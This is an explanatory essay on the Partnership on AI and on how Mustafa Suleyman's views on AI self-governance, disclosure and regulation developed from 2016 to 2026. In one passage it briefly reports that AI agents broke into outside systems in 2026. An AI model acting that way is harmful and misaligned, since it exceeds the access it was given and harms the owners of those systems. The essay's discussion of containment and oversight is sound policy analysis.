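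Access Now joined in 2019, hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", as it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020, and complained publicly. In its resignation letter, it thanked PAI for the chance to meet others in the field but said there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not seen PAI encourage companies to consult civil society systematically.

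Access Now's other reason was that it wanted an outright ban on face recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It accepted that PAI's publications could never match that position because the members' views differed so radically. Any organisation that seeks agreement between sellers of a technology and people who want to ban it will have this problem, even if every member has an equal say. Access Now decided its time was better spent on governments, some of which were becoming open to bans.

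Lyons replied through VentureBeat that PAI worked closely with companies to change their behaviour, but that consensus among such different members took time. PAI had been running programmes for only two years, and she expected more results over the next year. This was a reasonable answer to the charge that companies had not changed yet, but it did not address the claim that civil society's role was shrinking. Nonprofit, civic and human rights groups made up more than half of PAI's members by then, but Access Now's complaint was about how much influence they had.

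### Who runs PAI in 2026

In 2026 the Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, to chair the board. He is the first chair from outside the founding companies, after Horvitz of Microsoft and Jerremy Holland of Apple. The vice-chairs are Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab, and Premkumar Natarajan, chief scientist at the bank Capital One. Natarajan previously held Amazon's seat.

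The wider board is still mixed. The Partnership on AI had earlier appointed Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation, and two computer scientists, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University. Helen King of Google DeepMind and Christina Colclough, who works on workers' rights, joined in 2025. At the end of that year the board had 17 members, about half of them from companies. One was Brittany Smith of OpenAI, which joined PAI as a nonprofit and now competes with most of the founders.

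## What did Suleyman want from industry self-governance, and did his view change?

In 2016 Suleyman wanted rival AI companies to share good practice and let outsiders question their work. He did not publicly ask for enforceable rules. By 2026 he was defending regulation and saying that companies should not build AI they cannot align, or make reliably act as people intend. But he still supported voluntary agreements, and while he was at DeepMind, the company had privately sought much stronger oversight than PAI offered.

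Other people described what Suleyman was doing as "self-governance". He did not use the term in his launch post, his joint statement with Corrado or the remarks The Guardian quoted. The closest contemporary phrase, "self-policing", came from Markoff's report on the secret talks.

### What he asked for in 2016

In the launch post, Suleyman argued that AI would fulfil its potential only with enough "public engagement, transparency, and ethical discussion", however good the algorithms and data were. He said AI needed accountability because of its potential for good, whereas Horvitz had talked about public anxiety.

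Suleyman expected PAI to break down barriers between the companies' AI teams so that they could work together on hard ethical questions. He also wanted people in other fields to be able to "understand, assess and engage with" the companies' research. Outsiders can't assess a system unless its developer shows them something, but Suleyman did not say what companies should show. His joint statement with Corrado, which The Guardian printed, was no more specific. The two men wanted AI teams to "share best practices", look for ways to increase the benefits to society, and deal with ethical concerns.

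Suleyman twice promised new models of accountability but never described one. PAI's evenly split board could have been what he had in mind, although it oversaw PAI and had no authority over the companies.

Suleyman neither called for legislation nor argued against it. This is weak evidence of his views on legislation, because the founders had just said that PAI did not intend to lobby, and as interim co-chair he had good reason to avoid the subject.

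### The ethics board and the talks with Google

At the launch, Suleyman also said that PAI "doesn't replace" the ethics board that Google had agreed to when it bought DeepMind, and that the two complemented each other. He told The Guardian that DeepMind had been working very hard on the board and making progress "toward" it, which suggests it was not yet operating. DeepMind had regularly declined to discuss the board or say who was on it.

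*The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, describes a failed private meeting of a safety board in August 2015. Elon Musk hosted it at his rocket company, SpaceX, and four months later helped launch OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind. An outside adviser had become a rival, which is an obvious danger when a company asks other technologists to oversee it.

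DeepMind's founders then tried to change how the company itself was governed. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent Alphabet, and three independent members. They also planned a company without shareholders, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion to support the effort, according to Mallaby. The plan failed. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021, after Suleyman had left DeepMind, that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind remains part of Google.

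The proposed board would have had a very different kind of power from PAI's, mainly because it would have governed a company that was building AI, whereas PAI's directors governed a nonprofit that gave advice. The balance of votes also differed. If each group of three on the proposed board voted together, any two groups could outvote the third, so the independents could decide a dispute between DeepMind and Alphabet. On PAI's evenly split board, neither side could outvote the other.

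Removing the shareholders would also have reduced a commercial pressure that PAI did not address. Directors of an ordinary company are under pressure to earn a return for its owners, so they may find it hard to hold back a profitable product that puts other people at risk. Some of that pressure would have remained, because Alphabet would have kept three board seats and even a billion dollars would not have paid for DeepMind's research indefinitely.

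Both schemes were private, and neither would have given the public or a regulator a right to intervene. But the DeepMind plan shows that PAI's founders were prepared to consider stronger oversight than PAI. It is harder to tell how much of the plan was Suleyman's own, because he was one of DeepMind's three co-founders and Mallaby's book centres on Hassabis.

### From ethics research to doubts about the industry

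Suleyman had direct experience of outside scrutiny through DeepMind Health. In 2016 the company appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its healthcare work and publish an annual report. The reviewers could criticise DeepMind in public, which was a more definite form of accountability than anything in PAI's tenets. But the panel depended on the company, and it ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it would absorb the health team.

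In July 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had failed to comply with data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The ruling was against the hospital, but Suleyman and Dominic King, the clinician who led DeepMind Health with him, admitted in a blog post that they had concentrated on what doctors and nurses wanted and had not seen that the work also needed to be accountable to patients and the public. Nine months earlier, at PAI's launch, Suleyman had promised new models of accountability.

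The following month, less than a year after he had helped to launch PAI, he looked to governments for help with a different problem, one he did not expect companies to handle by themselves. He was among 116 founders of robotics and AI companies who signed an open letter to the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to. They asked the countries negotiating over such weapons to find a way to protect people from them.

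In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, led by Verity Harding and Sean Legassick. It aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. The unit recruited outside advisers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle, and funded research elsewhere. This was close to what Suleyman had asked of PAI in 2016, except that one company ran it. The unit had no announced power to stop a DeepMind project.

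In a Wired article, *In 2018, AI will gain a moral compass*, Suleyman predicted that the ethics and social effects of AI would become one of the most pressing subjects of research that year. He criticised the technology industry for replacing difficult judgements about values with simple numbers it could track and improve, and wanted the public to have a direct part in decisions. He acknowledged that this would be a radical change for companies used to settling problems themselves. The article was more critical of the industry than his launch post, but he was still mainly asking companies to behave differently.

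By January 2019, when he and Ito had the conversation about "whitewashing" that The Intercept described, he may have been more disillusioned.

### The turn to the state

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded the AI company Inflection with Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. In July 2023 Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. The other six were OpenAI, Anthropic and four founding members of PAI: Amazon, Google, Meta (formerly Facebook) and Microsoft.

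The voluntary commitments Suleyman made on his company's behalf were more concrete than PAI's tenets. The companies agreed to have both employees and outsiders test their systems before release, to report publicly on the systems' capabilities and limits, and to protect the files containing their most valuable models from theft. They also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments. There were still no penalties, but the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered largely the same issues.

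Within weeks he suggested a way to make the commitments compulsory. He told the Financial Times that the United States should let companies buy Nvidia's advanced AI chips only if they agreed to standards at least as strict as those seven companies had accepted in the White House commitments. Almost every leading developer needed those chips, so the government could impose the standards on companies that had not volunteered.

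He set out the wider argument in *The Coming Wave*, which he published in September 2023 with the writer Michael Bhaskar. The book is about "containment", by which Suleyman means society's ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down powerful technologies. He thought that AI and synthetic biology would spread quickly because they were useful and getting cheaper, and because companies and countries were competing over them. Voluntary restraint is weakest under this kind of competition, because a company that holds back on its own might lose to one that doesn't.

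Suleyman wanted governments to hire more technical experts, license the most advanced systems, change how they tax capital, and negotiate treaties. He thought that limits on chip supply could provide more time. But he also wrote that regulation was not enough, since legislatures are slow and national laws don't apply abroad. He therefore also wanted technical safety research, audits, companies with a purpose beyond profit, and public pressure. In the book, he discussed DeepMind's failed attempt at a new corporate structure, but he still wanted other companies to try something similar.

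In *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay for Foreign Affairs that August, Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that governments could not govern AI without the companies, because the companies understood and controlled so much of it. They wanted technology firms to take part in international negotiations. Suleyman was running one of those companies at the time, and a sceptic could fairly object that the proposal would let the companies help write their own rules, as critics had said of PAI in 2016.

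### What he has said at Microsoft

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 as chief executive of Microsoft AI, a post he still held at the start of December 2026. His first major statement there about the most advanced systems was the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He described superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance, and said that too few people were asking "what kind of AI does the world really want?" His answer was AI that stays under human control and serves people. He promised this restraint while announcing that Microsoft was setting up a team to compete in building superintelligence.

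His demands became more specific in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems and an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 14 September Microsoft published a code of conduct for its own models, with a chain of command and a set of constraints. The same day, Suleyman said in an interview (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*) that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate, which he defined as "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties".

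This is much clearer than what he asked for in 2016. If a company discloses what a model can do, such as whether it can break into computer systems, outsiders can check and may find a danger that the company missed or played down. Gao (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* that Suleyman had also praised OpenAI for disclosing a safety incident.

Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had floated the idea of independent evaluators for years, but nobody had settled who would be neutral enough, what evaluators working inside a company would do, when they would start or how regulators would fit in. Companies could have begun to answer all but the last of these questions among themselves. Suleyman also said that he and other chief executives had been discussing safety and the pace of development for years, which makes the lack of an agreed evaluator look worse.

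Dario Amodei of Anthropic had gone further two days earlier, committing to give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Suleyman declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that Sam Altman of OpenAI had hinted at.

Four days later he said on CNBC that the industry's new caution was responsible and not self-interested. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he named himself, Musk, Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as people who had moved to the same view. There was less agreement than this list suggests, since Zuckerberg had declined to join the proposal for coordination that week and Microsoft had not publicly accepted it either.

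On the day of the CNBC interview, four consumers sued four other AI companies over the effort to slow development, alleging that the competitors had unlawfully agreed to hold back their products. The slowdown the laboratories were now discussing may carry more legal risk than PAI's work. Competition law usually gives rivals little trouble for publishing advice on testing for bias, but an agreement to delay better products may harm customers. Herrera noted that AI executives had previously suggested a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent. If they are right, companies can't carry out the strongest kind of self-governance without the state.

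By then Suleyman was openly defending the state's role. He told CNBC that regulation was not a nasty word, and that everything of value had been through standards bodies involving industry, the public and Congress. On CNN he said regulation was a way to build shared norms and standards and need not slow companies down, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：不应以中国AI进展为由反对监管* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. He also rejected the argument that China's progress was a reason for the United States to neglect safety. His position put him at odds with the government that would have to write the rules, since President Trump had just promised never to hinder the industry.

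But he was defending a fairly comfortable form of regulation, in which companies help set the standards and may not have to slow down. In *The Coming Wave*, he had proposed licences that a regulator could refuse, which would be harder on Microsoft.

Suleyman took his firmest position on 30 November, when he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). He said companies should "stop entirely" in that case. PAI never tried to limit what companies may build. Someone would still have to decide when a model has failed the test, and a developer that has spent billions of dollars on the model is a poor judge. Disclosure to third parties would help, but only if the company had to act on what they found.

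### Lost faith, or one layer among several?

One interpretation is that Suleyman tried voluntary oversight for years, watched it fail and turned to governments. The order of events supports this. The Google safety board failed in 2015, Google turned down DeepMind's plan for independence, and the health reviewers lost their role when Google took over the team. If the Intercept account is right, he was privately calling corporate AI ethics whitewashing by early 2019. Four years later he was arguing for licences and treaties, neither of which he had mentioned when PAI began.

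The other interpretation is that he always wanted several kinds of oversight at once. When he launched PAI, he described it as a complement to the Google board, and DeepMind already had a separate panel for health. He appealed to the United Nations while PAI was still choosing its first projects. He also continued to support voluntary measures after he began to argue for state action, signing the White House commitments in 2023 and publishing Microsoft's code in 2026.

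The second interpretation fits the evidence better, although it makes his career look tidier than it was. He seems to have lost confidence that companies would restrain themselves without outside pressure, while still thinking their cooperation was necessary. He also came to expect more from that cooperation. In 2016 he wanted companies to talk to one another and to the public, and ten years later he wanted them to show outsiders what their models could do and to give up any model they could not control.
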